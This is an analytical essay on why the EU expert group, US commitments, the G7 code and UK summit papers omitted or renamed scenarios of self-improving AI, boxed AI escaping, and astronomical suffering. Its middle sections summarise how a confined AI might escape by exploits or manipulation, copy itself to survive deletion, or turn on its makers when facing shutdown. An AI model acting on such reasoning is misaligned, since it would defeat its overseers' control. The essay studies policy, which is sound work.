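# Why official AI risk frameworks left out self-improvement, boxing and suffering scenarios

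## Three scenarios, official risk lists and rival explanations for what was left out

Governments, international summits and AI developers publish lists of the AI risks they plan to assess or manage. For example, a developer might commit to testing whether each new model could help someone develop biological weapons, and a summit declaration might name the dangers that the signing countries agree to study.

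Well before official AI risk frameworks existed, a small literature described how advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Its writers repeatedly discussed AI systems that improve themselves until people can no longer keep up, systems that escape the confinement their makers built and, less often, futures in which AI causes suffering on a vast scale. Many later official documents omit these scenarios or use other names for them. One explanation is that the drafters wanted to avoid sounding speculative, and the strength of the evidence mattered little. Testing this explanation requires separating the scenarios, which involve quite different claims, and considering several more mundane explanations that would produce much the same documents.

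### The scenarios as early writers stated them

The statistician Irving John Good gave the classic statement of self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument also needs an unstated assumption that each round of improvement makes the next easy enough to keep the process going. If the design problems get harder faster than the designers get better, improvement levels off. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he did not mainly intend it as a warning. He did add the proviso that the machine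 should be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Later writers dropped the assumption that the machine would be docile, and their scenario ends in catastrophe. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, by Turchin and Denkenberger, takes as its baseline a version drawn mainly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and a 2008 paper by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this version, AI power grows steadily until one system reaches the threshold of self-improvement. That system then outperforms its rivals by many orders of magnitude and becomes a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the top of the world order.

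Turchin and Denkenberger tried to work out whether one AI system would pull far ahead of the others. They guessed that about 100 teams were trying to build general AI and that all would succeed within two years of each other, evenly spaced, which puts roughly seven days between successes. Since an AI system has to test each new version of itself, they thought seven days might be too short to gain a decisive lead, and expected several systems to take off at once. The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on an order-of-magnitude guess and an assumption about spacing, and uses no measurements of self-improvement.

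In the self-improvement scenario, an AI system helps build more capable successors, these do the same, and progress outruns human control. This is somewhat broader than a lone machine rewriting its own code. People may take part in the early rounds, as Turchin and Denkenberger also supposed.

The second idea follows from Good's proviso about docility. If its makers can't count on an AI system being docile, perhaps they can confine it so that it cannot affect the outside world. Early writers called this boxing, while later writers mostly call it containment or sandboxing. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied a strict form of it, the "Oracle AI", which only answers questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but could still be dangerous.

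A boxed AI can still be dangerous because people act on its answers. Turchin and Denkenberger retell an example from the novelist Stanisław Lem, who in 1963 imagined an oracle given the task of stopping population growth. It recommends a toothpaste and, separately, a treatment for baldness. Each is harmless alone, but together they activate two genes that are dangerous in combination. The oracle does this without malice and without leaving its box, while searching for a solution to the problem its owners set.

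The more familiar boxing story does end in escape. Developers keep a system confined, the system would achieve its goals better outside, and it gets out through a technical weakness or by manipulating someone. It then hides on the internet while it gathers resources. Why a confined system would take the risk is the subject of a small model by Carl Shulman, which Kaj Sotala used in a 2018 book chapter that later appeared in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024). A rational system turns on people when

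P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation),

where P is its own estimate of the chance of success and each U is the expected utility, by its own goals, of that outcome. A good box lowers P. But a system that expects its makers to delete it gets little from cooperating, so the right-hand side falls too, and then even a poor chance may be worth taking. Confinement and the threat of shutdown can therefore pull against each other.

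Escape may not be necessary. Sotala's summary of his own chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), lists reasons people might release a system on purpose: profit or competition, crime, ethical conviction, confidence that it is safe, and desperation. It also describes a system that stays formally confined but still runs a company, because its advice has never been wrong and no employee wants to risk a job by overruling it. A risk list that mentions only escape would miss both cases.

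Suffering scenarios concern what an AI-shaped future contains, however the AI came to power. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defined a suffering risk, or s-risk, as one whose bad outcome would bring severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an earlier Center on Long-Term Risk essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, instead compared the amount of suffering with expected future suffering. Neither definition requires that the future be bad on balance. In the essay's example, an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones is an s-risk, though not an existential risk in the usual sense.

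Sotala and Gloor traced several routes to such an outcome. In the one they called "suffering subroutines", a superintelligent AI controls great resources and has goals that give suffering no weight. It builds large numbers of subordinate agents to do its work. Pain steers animal behaviour effectively, so agents that feel something like pain may take the fewest resources to build, and their numbers multiply as the AI expands into space. In "mind crime", a term of Bostrom's, the AI runs simulations of people detailed enough to be conscious, studies them under various conditions and then destroys them. In "flawed realization", its goals are nearly right, but the remaining error fills an intended utopia with misery. Sotala and Gloor added extortion, in which an AI in conflict with someone who cares about suffering could cause it or threaten to. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*,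 later sorted such cases by whether the suffering is a side effect, is inflicted deliberately or arises from processes that involve no agent.

All the suffering scenarios that involve artificial minds depend on whether such minds can suffer, which Sotala and Gloor acknowledged as a major open question. Good's argument concerns developing abilities that researchers could in principle test, but it is much less clear what observation would show whether a worker program is in pain.

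### What the early catalogues included

By 2018 researchers were collecting these ideas into catalogues. Sotala's chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* aimed to show that things could go wrong in many ways, any one of which could be enough to cause a catastrophe. He was responding to critics who said the standard takeover story relied on too many specific details. Sotala agreed with them on this point, but some also thought that refuting one premise was enough to dismiss the whole subject.

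Sotala split the story into parts that readers can combine in different ways. His summary table lists an "intelligence explosion" as one of several sources of AI capability, alongside cyberwarfare, biological warfare, social manipulation and a gradual shift of power to machines. It lists escape as one of several ways for an AI to gain autonomy. His "classic takeover" combines the intelligence explosion with escape, while his "gradual takeover" uses neither, as companies and governments hand over one function after another. He also lowered the threshold for what counts, from world domination to any advantage that could cause ten million or more deaths.

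Turchin and Denkenberger arranged much the same material by time, so that self-improvement and boxing are successive stages of one scenario. A "seed AI" begins to improve itself and turns against its creators. It then spends a period as a "jailed AI", and after escaping it is a "hidden AI" that doesn't yet have enough power to take over.

Suffering appears in neither catalogue. Turchin and Denkenberger defined a catastrophe as human extinction or the end of civilisation, and explicitly excluded s-risks and mind crime. Sotala wrote that arguments for AI risk usually combine two claims, that an AI could become capable enough to do great harm and that its values could lead it to do so, and said he would examine only the first. That largely excludes the question of what an AI would fill the future with, which is about its values.

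Embarrassment is an unlikely explanation for Sotala's omission of suffering. He and Gloor had published their paper on astronomical suffering under the Foundational Research Institute's name the year before, and he wrote the summary of his chapter for the same institute. He left suffering out because he had defined his topic in a way that excluded it. The same may be true of lists written by ministries and companies, whose reasons are harder to see.

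It also means that the three scenarios were not equally prominent to begin with. Bostrom's book covered all of them, although Sotala and Gloor noted that it was mainly concerned with extinction and gave mind crime only some discussion. Self-improvement and escape were standard topics in the literature that officials could borrow from. Suffering was a marginal topic, and a drafter in 2018 could have read both catalogues without learning much about it.

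Advocates of the suffering scenarios knew that they sounded strange. The Center for Reducing Suffering grants that such scenarios "may seem far-fetched at first". The Center on Long-Term Risk took up the objection that they are speculative, perhaps extremely so, and replied with the same argument Sotala used, that each route may be unlikely but only one has to happen. The logic is sound. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* sets out that in a disjunctive model, the probability of disaster is at least as high as that of any single route. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are five independent routes with a 5% chance each. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. But the AI routes to vast suffering share some preconditions, such as that artificial minds can suffer. If the 5% figures hold only once those preconditions are met, and the preconditions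 have a 10% chance, the total drops to about 2%. Listing more routes doesn't answer doubts about the preconditions they share, so a sceptical drafter could accept the logic and still call the result speculative.

In this early literature, a remark by Turchin and Denkenberger comes closest to the respectability explanation. They called AI risks "orphaned" if earlier authors had mentioned them but current scientific discussion no longer included them. They suggested that some risks may be more "fashionable" than others, or that conflicts between groups of researchers may push some out, but they did not test either possibility.

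### Official frameworks, and the ways a scenario can be missing

An official framework is a document in which a government, an intergovernmental process or an AI developer states which AI risks it will assess or manage. This includes codes of practice, summit declarations, national risk taxonomies and company safety policies. Academic catalogues like Sotala's do not count, nor do speeches by ministers or chief executives, although the speeches are useful evidence of what the people behind a framework believed.

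Some documents are only partly official, such as guidelines written by government-appointed independent experts, or a scientific report that a government commissioned but that binds nobody. It makes sense to include these where the government gave the writers the job of identifying risks, though a scientific report and a legal code serve different purposes.

A scenario can be missing from a framework because someone deleted it during drafting. To show this, a researcher needs at least two versions of the text, or a participant's account of the missing version. For example, the European Commission's expert group cut its section on long-term risks to a footnote in 2018–2019. A cut like this proves that the drafters knew of the scenario and that somebody wanted it removed or shortened, but it doesn't prove why.

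The drafters may also never have considered the scenario. Its absence from every known draft is consistent with this, but also with the group discussing it and giving up before anyone wrote a paragraph. Ignorance deserves more weight than usual for suffering scenarios, because the Center on Long-Term Risk attributed the neglect of s-risks partly to unawareness. It also blamed people's reluctance to dwell on horrible possibilities and the term "existential risk", which formally covers more than extinction but is often used to mean only that. None of these explanations depends on anyone fearing for their reputation.

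The remaining possibility is that the scenario was reclassified and stays under another name or inside a broader category. Escape from a box may become part of "loss of control", the official umbrella term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Self-improvement may become AI research automation, which can be measured by how much AI research AI systems do themselves. The new name isn't necessarily a euphemism. Sotala had argued on analytical grounds for breaking the dramatic story into more general parts, and a committee might have chosen "loss of control" over "the AI escapes" for the same reasons.

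But renaming a scenario can also leave part of it out. A developer that measures research automation covers the first step of the self-improvement scenario but may not address the last, in which AI progress becomes too fast to control. Little has been lost if the new category requires the same tests, thresholds or precautions as the old one would.

### Rival explanations and what they predict

According to the respectability hypothesis, drafters leave out a risk because naming it would make them look unserious, regardless of the evidence for it. The most obvious rival explanation is that the evidence was weak and the drafters honestly said so.

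If official bodies choose risks by evidence, they should hold every risk to the same standard. A body that drops runaway self-improvement because nobody has observed it should also drop familiar risks that nobody has observed, such as a mass-casualty attack with an AI-designed pathogen. And it should restore self-improvement to the list when experiments or incidents supply evidence, allowing time to revise the document.

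If drafters left these scenarios out because they sounded too strange to be respectable, we would expect them to demand evidence for strange-sounding risks that they don't demand for ordinary-sounding ones. We would also expect them to cut scenarios between drafts without having learned anything new about the risk, and to take those scenarios more seriously in private, or after leaving the job, than they did in the text they signed.

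Neither set of predictions gives a clean test. Comparing an omitted scenario with a familiar risk works only if the two are equally unproven, and a defender of the list can usually find a difference. Terrorists and pathogens exist, and analysts can reason from past attacks, whereas no machine had escaped its designers' control when Good or Bostrom wrote. The prediction that scenarios return when evidence appears has a different weakness. A serious incident both provides evidence and makes the subject respectable, often in the same week, so a scenario that returns after an incident fits both explanations. Cases with only evidence or only respectability are more informative, such as a scenario that returns after prominent people endorse it without new findings, or one that stays off a list despite good findings that few people noticed.

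The other explanations have their own mechanisms, and so their own signs.

| Explanation | Why the scenario goes missing | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| No way to measure | Nobody can write a test or a threshold for it | Other untestable risks go too, even well-supported ones; the scenario returns as whatever part of it someone can test |
| Limited legal mandate | The law or terms of reference do not reach it | The limit predates the drafting; the same officials discuss the risk freely in documents with a wider remit |
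| Need for consensus | Any participant can block an item | Final texts are narrower than the chair's drafts; larger groups of signatories agree on vaguer wording |
| Commercial or national interest | Naming it would bring duties, costs or a strategic disadvantage | The risk appears in speeches and voluntary texts and disappears where obligations attach |
| Reclassification | It has not gone missing | The same tests or duties apply under another name |

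Self-interest and concern for respectability are easy to confuse, since either can lead an author to leave out a risk that he privately believes in. They can be told apart by where the author stays quiet. Someone afraid of ridicule should avoid the scenario everywhere, and most of all in public speech. A company protecting itself from regulation has a strong reason to keep the scenario out of a binding code, but no reason to avoid it at a conference, where talking about it creates no obligations.

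Difficulty of measurement is a separate explanation from lack of evidence, because a drafter may be convinced that a risk is real and still not know what test to list for it. This is close to legibility, which is how easily decision-makers can understand a risk and see whether it has been solved. If this explanation is right, suffering scenarios should be the least likely to be included, because so little about suffering in machines can currently be measured. Self-improvement should be the most likely once someone finds a way to measure how much of the research AI systems do.

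A single document will rarely settle which of these explanations is right. A committee might delete a paragraph on AI systems escaping confinement and record that the material was "too speculative". One member may mean that no experiment supports the scenario, and another that no auditor could check for it. A third may expect newspapers to print a picture of a killer robot beside the committee's name. All three could vote for the deletion, and the minutes would not show which reason had prevailed.

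A risk's lack of respectability and the lack of evidence for it can also cause each other. If researchers avoid an unfashionable risk, as Turchin and Denkenberger suspected, nobody gathers evidence on it, and a committee that later applies an evidence standard honestly will find none. The risk would then have been left out because of decisions about funding and careers made years earlier, which leave no trace in the committee's drafts. But a subject may also have become unfashionable because competent people looked at it and found little, and the committee would find it hard to tell which had happened.

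Comparing documents separates the rival explanations better than reading one alone. Useful comparisons include what the same people wrote under different mandates, a draft before and after an objection, and the treatment of a scenario before and after an experiment. Each holds some possible causes fixed while others vary. Participants' own accounts also help, but they call for some caution. People who lost an argument over a draft are more likely to talk about it afterwards than people who won, and it is more comfortable for them to remember that the other side was afraid of looking silly than that it found their evidence unconvincing.

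## 2018–2019: the European expert group cuts its section on long-term risks to a footnote

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) to write ethics guidelines for the people who build and use AI systems, and a separate set of recommendations on policy and investment. The group had 52 members. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, gave the breakdown as 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society in slides he showed at the European Parliament (2019).

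The group published a draft of the guidelines on 18 December 2018 and the final version on 8 April 2019. The draft had a section on long-term risks that covered suffering in machines and self-improving AI. For the final version, the members cut the section and moved its remaining examples into a single footnote. The guidelines were non-binding and only partly official, but the Commission welcomed them on the day they came out.

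### Section 5.5 of the December draft

The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) lists five "critical concerns" towards the end of its first chapter. Four involve things that companies or governments were already doing or trying to do: identifying people without their consent, deploying AI systems that pass as human, scoring citizens, and developing weapons that select and attack targets on their own. The fifth, section 5.5, is titled "Potential longer-term concerns".

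The members opened section 5.5 by noting that it had proven "highly controversial" among them and that they had not agreed how far its contents were a cause for concern. They conceded that all current AI works only in particular domains and needs trained people to specify its targets. They called long-term concerns "by their very nature speculative" and said that the probability of such scenarios may be very low and that the examples seemed to belong to the very distant future. They listed the examples anyway because the harm could in some instances be very high.

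The three examples were artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and "unsupervised recursively self-improving" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can understand or learn any intellectual task a person can. The group put the arguments for them in footnotes 18 to 20.

Footnote 18, on consciousness, contains the suffering scenario. The drafters admitted that no theory of consciousness is widely accepted. But they thought that if artificial consciousness is possible, building it could create "potentially large amounts of suffering" in machines, and that some future systems might need rights of their own. They added that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan had already declared that they aimed to build it. This scenario is more modest than the ones Sotala and Gloor described, because it requires only that a laboratory succeed in making conscious systems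 and then make many of them, without superintelligence or expansion into space. Metzinger, who had already called for a moratorium on research that risks creating artificial suffering, was among the section's supporters.

In footnote 19 the group defined a moral agent as a system that reaches normative judgements by itself and acts on them. The drafters feared that such systems would make it hard to keep humans responsible. This concern has little to do with the early catastrophe scenarios, but it was on the same list, and the later argument was as much about moral agents as about AGI.

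Footnote 20 describes a self-improvement scenario in which one generation of AGI develops the next, which may be more powerful. Even if the designers carefully built human values into the first generation, nothing guarantees that later generations would keep them. Good's argument was about accelerating ability, but the drafters made no claim about speed and worried only that values would drift. They added that their argument did not yet apply to current AI systems, or to systems that improve their internal models by gathering experience.

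The last of the four notes, footnote 21, defines a "black swan" as an event so rare that perhaps nobody has observed it, with a probability that scientific methods cannot compute. If nobody can compute the probability, then the main text's "very low" is a guess, and multiplying an unknown probability by a very large harm gives no usable number. The drafters did not attempt this calculation, but recommended keeping these areas in view and investing resources to reduce the uncertainty about them.

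Section 5.5 placed no demands on companies selling AI products, and its footnotes cited no research. The section before it, on autonomous weapons, cited a European Parliament resolution. A member who wanted section 5.5 removed could fairly have said that it offered arguments without evidence, although its supporters had already called it speculative.

Section 5.5 does not mention the boxing scenario, in which an AI escapes from confinement, so the cuts made between December and April did not remove it. None of the published accounts mentions anyone proposing it. The public drafting history therefore covers only two of the three early scenarios, self-improvement and suffering.

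### From December to April

The group asked the public for specific input on section 5.5. By the time the European Commission closed the consultation on 1 February 2019, more than 500 comments had arrived.

The public comments did not help much. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, gives the most detailed account of the process. She had coordinated the group for the Commission and wrote the article in her own name. The comments contradicted one another on several topics, and her "most blatant example" was whether to include AGI and artificial moral agents at all. The commenters split in much the same way as the members had, so the members could not have settled the matter by deferring to the public. Smuha does not give a count for either side, so it is unclear which view was more popular in the consultation.

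Some organisations that might have defended the section had other priorities. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge studies threats to human survival, so self-improving AI is an obvious subject for it. Yet the summary of CSER's *Response to the European Commission’s High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's Draft* (2019) recommends learning from the cybersecurity community, exploring models of openness, promoting a culture of responsibility and developing technological and policy solutions. *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, which the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch wrote with members of a Swiss research task force, disputed the idea in the draft's title. These two responses, out of hundreds, may be unrepresentative.

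The members met in January, twice in February and for the last time on 18 and 19 March. The Commission had given the 52 members nine months to write the guidelines and wanted the second report soon afterwards. They had hoped to test their practical assessment list on real cases before publishing it, but did not have time. Even so, according to Smuha, they debated AGI and artificial moral agents until the last hour of the last meeting, and no other point caused as much discussion.

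Towards the end of the process, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom worked with Metzinger on some text to try to save part of the section. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, reports that none of this text appeared in the final version.

The European Commission's web page dates the final *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* to 8 April 2019. The expert group released a summary of the main criticisms and its responses the same day. The final guidelines keep a short passage on longer-term concerns in general, with a footnote on specific examples. According to the footnote, some think that strong AI (a near-synonym for AGI), artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and superintelligence could be examples of such concerns, while many others consider this unrealistic. The journalists Klöver and Fanta therefore slightly overstated the cut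 when they wrote in *No red lines* that the long-term section had "disappeared completely", leaving only a hint in a footnote.

The cut removed the reasoning as well as most of the words. The April footnote mentions that some experts worry about artificial consciousness, but not that they worry because conscious machines might suffer. It also mentions AGI and superintelligence, which are kinds of system, but leaves out the December draft's description of self-improvement, a process in which one system builds the next and human values get lost on the way. The new labels hardly amount to a reclassification, because they carry no tests or duties and do not refer the reader back to the original argument, though the December section had no tests or duties either.

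### Who wanted the section out

Metzinger immediately criticized the guidelines in public. In extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and complained that they ignored long-term risks. He also called them a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best text in the world on the subject. He accused industry of cultivating ethical debates "to buy time" and delay effective regulation, in a passage that Haggstrom quotes with approval. Another passage lists long-term risks among the subjects on which the real substance of the guidelines "has been destroyed".

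In their fuller account, Klöver and Fanta describe two separate disputes, with different people on the winning side of each. Their account doesn't support the conclusion that company representatives removed section 5.5, though these passages can suggest it when read together.

The dispute involving industry was over "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. Metzinger said he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the job of defining them. They held workshops and came up with autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by facial recognition and AI systems that operate in disguise. According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby association Digitaleurope,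 had made sure it was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

This looks like commercial self-interest. A red line could one day become a ban more easily than a "concern" could, and the December draft kept the four subjects under the weaker label. Companies had less reason to fight Section 5.5, which called for research and did not threaten any product. They may still have disliked it, since Pachl said that industry participants were keen to play down the risks of AI in general.

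The opponents Klöver and Fanta name in the dispute over long-term risks are two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Klöver and Fanta report that both threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in the document. They hint at a commercial tie by adding that Floridi had recently wanted to advise Google on its ethics board, but an advisory role at one company is weak evidence that he was acting for the industry. Neither Dignum nor Floridi gives a reason in the article, and neither appears to have explained the threat publicly since.

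Smuha's account fits this better than it fits Metzinger's general charge. She wrote that on the most controversial points, including AGI, the dividing lines "often did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". As the group's coordinator, she had some interest in defending its composition, which critics had attacked. Klöver and Fanta count 26 industry representatives, including lobby associations, which is half the group, against four ethics experts. But they also put two academics at the centre of the opposition, even though their report is hostile to industry and relies heavily on Metzinger. Since this supports Smuha's account and doesn't help their own case, she is probably right about the dividing lines.

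Metzinger also exaggerated how much had gone from the final document. He told Klöver and Fanta that it no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles. The phrase "red lines" had gone, but the final guidelines do state that certain fundamental rights are absolute and that nobody may trade them off. They also state that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the AI system should not go ahead in that form.

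### What a consensus rule does to a disputed item

The group's rules of procedure called for adoption by consensus, which Smuha presents as a safeguard against any stakeholder group imposing its views on the others. But if consensus failed, the members could vote, and anyone who disagreed with the result could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion. Every member signed, with a statement on the first page that not all of them necessarily agreed with every sentence.

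No single member had a formal veto, but a threat to leave comes close to one, because a voluntary document gets much of its authority from the people who sign it. Losing Dignum and Floridi would have been especially awkward because they had helped develop the principles in the draft. The AI HLEG had taken its five ethical principles from a project called AI4People, whose main paper lists Floridi as first author and Dignum as a co-author.

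Under such a rule, one member who would rather leave than sign a paragraph can get it removed, even if the objection is wrong. A large group is likely to include such a member. If, for illustration, each of 52 members independently had a 2% chance of objecting that strongly to a given paragraph, the chance of at least one such objection would be 1 − 0.98^52, or about 65%.

Supporters of a paragraph can make the same threat. Metzinger could have refused to sign without section 5.5, or written a dissent. He did neither, presumably because he thought the rest of the document worth having. The outcome depended partly on who was more willing to walk away, so it is weak evidence about the merits of the scenarios. A footnote recording both opinions is roughly what one would expect when neither side can get the other to concede more.

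The removal of the "principle of beneficence", the idea that AI should do good, also supports this explanation. Smuha names it and AGI as two of the group's most controversial points. Beneficence came first among the five principles in the December draft. The April version has four principles and omits it, although a requirement on societal and environmental well-being covers some of the same ground. The pressure to seem respectable can hardly explain the removal, because nobody risks ridicule by writing that AI should do good. The drafting process could evidently remove a prominent and ordinary item once enough members had objected to it.

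The consensus rule does not fully explain why the group cut section 5.5 to a footnote. The members had attached a notice of disagreement to the entire list of critical concerns, yet covert AI systems, the tracking of individuals and autonomous weapons all stayed in the final text as named examples. Some members must have objected to section 5.5 more fiercely than anyone objected to the rest of the list, for reasons the rule does not explain.

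### Why the opponents objected

The accounts include no experiment, study or incident between December and April that made self-improving or conscious AI look less likely. A cut without new information is one sign of respectability pressure, but it is weak evidence here because the members published the draft while they were still arguing, and said so. The April text shows how the argument ended, and it could have ended that way without anyone changing their mind about the risk.

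Both sides seem to have agreed roughly on the odds. The drafters had written that the probability might be very low, and Metzinger conceded to Klöver and Fanta that the scenarios were very unlikely, but insisted that people should not ignore them. The two sides disagreed about whether a very unlikely harm belongs in ethics guidelines if it would be large enough. The footnote's word "unrealistic" is ambiguous on this point. It may mean that nobody had shown a route from the AI of 2019 to a conscious or self-improving system, which was true and much the same as what the drafters had said. Or it may mean that the probability was so small that no amount of harm could make up for it, which is a much stronger claim, and one the footnote contains no argument for.

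Smuha describes the disagreement similarly. She wrote that members widely accepted that assessing long-term risks was important, but fought over whether AGI and artificial moral agents were examples of such risks. Taken at face value, this means that the opponents thought the scenarios false or far-fetched but did not object to discussing long-term risk. A worry about appearances would have produced the same split, though, because "long-term risk" sounds normal in a government report, while the examples sound like science fiction.

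The purpose of the guidelines may also have counted against the section. The Commission wanted practical help for companies and other users of AI, and the group's task was to turn principles into questions that a developer could answer. It's hard to think of a useful question for a hospital or a bank about recursively self-improving AGI. Reducing scientific uncertainty is mainly work for research funders, and in its other report the group was writing to governments about investment. This would have been a respectable reason to move the topic elsewhere, but nobody gives it in the published accounts. The footnote instead records that many thought the examples unrealistic.

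The opponents could also have thought the section distracted from harms that were already happening. Some people with no commercial stake hold this view. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously, but argue that extreme positions about superintelligence have analytic weaknesses that undermine effective governance. AlgorithmWatch had also published the English version of the article that lamented the loss of section 5.5. The position paper appeared six years after the guidelines, so it isn't evidence of what Dignum or Floridi thought in March 2019. It does show that people can want superintelligence kept out of the discussion without being loyal to industry or afraid of ridicule.

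The only evidence of embarrassment is indirect. Klöver and Fanta described the scenarios as known from science fiction and put their account of the cut under a heading that begins "Long-term risks: Not reading well". These are the journalists' words, and no member of the group is on record as using them. Smuha joked in an introduction that AI ethics had once been an obscure field "for sci-fi loving philosophers" and had now become nearly mainstream. People in a newly respectable field might well want to keep their distance from science fiction, but the joke is weak evidence of what the group's 52 members thought.

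The threat to withdraw is more telling, because a member who only thought section 5.5 mistaken had less drastic ways to respond. The group could cover the disagreement with its general disclaimer, as it already had in December, and any member could write a dissent. Threatening to leave over one subsection that was presented as speculative and imposed no requirements suggests that Dignum and Floridi thought including it would do damage. They may have feared for the guidelines' credibility or their own reputations, or thought the subsection would draw attention away from people AI was already harming. Only the concern for credibility or reputation is respectability pressure, and the public record does not show whether Dignum or Floridi felt it.

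## 2023: governments write loss of control into their first frontier AI texts

The European footnote of April 2019 recorded that many people considered superintelligence and artificial consciousness unrealistic. In October 2023 British officials wrote that nobody could rule out an existential threat from AI, and a week later ministers at an international summit discussed how people might lose control of it. The texts governments published that year concern "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models. Several include parts of the escape and self-improvement scenarios, but none includes suffering in machines.

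### What developers agreed to look for

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to "red-team" their models, meaning to have people probe them for dangerous behaviour. They would give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the control of physical systems, societal risks such as bias, and models' capacity to copy themselves, or "self-replicate".

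Self-replication belongs to the escape scenario. A system that has got out of its box can survive the deletion of the original if it has copied itself to other computers. The companies' list doesn't include this explanation, and a reader without the background might wonder why copying is listed beside bioweapons. The list also contains nothing about models training other models, loss of control or existential threats.

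The promise also required red-teaming only for major public releases, and only if the model was more powerful than any already released. It did not require a developer to test a model that it kept in-house and used for AI research, although a self-improvement scenario could well begin that way.

In October the G7 group of large democracies issued similar voluntary guidance, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Its list of risks repeats parts of the American list word for word. The G7 added "or training other models" to the item on self-replication, but that phrase covers only the first step of the self-improvement scenario.

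The G7 added the risk of a "chain reaction" whose effects could reach an entire city, field of activity or community. That is the largest harm the G7 described, and it is far smaller than extinction. Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* quoted the code's warnings on self-replication and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and took them as a "tacit endorsement" of the view that AI may threaten humanity as nuclear war does. This reads too much into the code, because such weapons and self-copying computer worms already exist, and neither warning needs an existential threat to justify it.

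A better explanation for the choice of self-replication is that it is easier to test than most other parts of the escape scenario. OpenAI had reported in March that the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, ran preliminary tests of whether OpenAI's new model, GPT-4, could replicate on its own, and that the model was ineffective at it.

In May, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Two months later, their companies' commitments included self-replication but not extinction. If prominent endorsements had decided the wording, we would expect the commitments to include extinction and leave out self-replication. Measurability predicts the wording they used, but so does commercial interest, because signing a one-sentence statement creates no duties for a company.

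### The British discussion paper

The UK government published three papers on 25 October to prepare for its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* describes them as a discussion paper on capabilities and risks, a security report looking ahead to 2025, and a paper by the Government Office for Science on future risks. The first and third are relevant to the older scenarios, and officials labelled both as not being government policy.

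The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* gives the summit's scope as frontier models plus narrower systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. Weaker general models and low-risk narrow systems were out of scope. Officials drew the boundary by what a system can do, whether or not anyone had yet recorded the harm. They did set something like an evidence standard, writing that the paper "focuses on evidence for risks", but added that it omits many risks and gives only salient examples.

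They sorted the examples under three headings: societal harms, misuse and loss of control. They described two routes to loss of control. People may hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or more effective, until taking the decisions back becomes too difficult. Or AI systems may act to increase their own influence. Sotala distinguishes gradual from classic takeovers in much the same way.

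The second route requires a system that is disposed to reduce human control and able to do so despite countermeasures. The disposition might come from unintended goals or from a person's instructions. The officials noted that some people regard advanced AI systems as humanity's natural successors, which recalls Sotala's point that somebody might release a system out of ethical conviction. They drew on the early literature, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the claim that many unintended goals would be easier to achieve with less human control.

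The officials had modest evidence that AI systems were able to escape human control. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from an opinionated language model, and afterwards reported agreeing with its opinion considerably more often. On "autonomous replication and adaptation", the officials said that no current system could do it, but that researchers had found AI agents able to perform some relevant tasks. The Alignment Research Center had tested four agents built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, which were too limited to evade a search for them. According to a footnote elsewhere in the paper, they were inconsistent at listing the top ten BBC news articles and could not identify a company's recent hires.

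The officials therefore called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". They were less sceptical about misuse, writing that AI would almost certainly keep lowering barriers for less sophisticated attackers. They had some evidence for this in hacking, since users of underground forums already claimed to be writing malware with ChatGPT. They had much less evidence for biological weapons, and conceded that it was unclear whether frontier models offered anything beyond a web search, because studies had not yet controlled for this. They still included both biological weapons and loss of control, treating the two roughly as evenly as an honest evidence standard should, although their language was more guarded about loss of control, the stranger risk.

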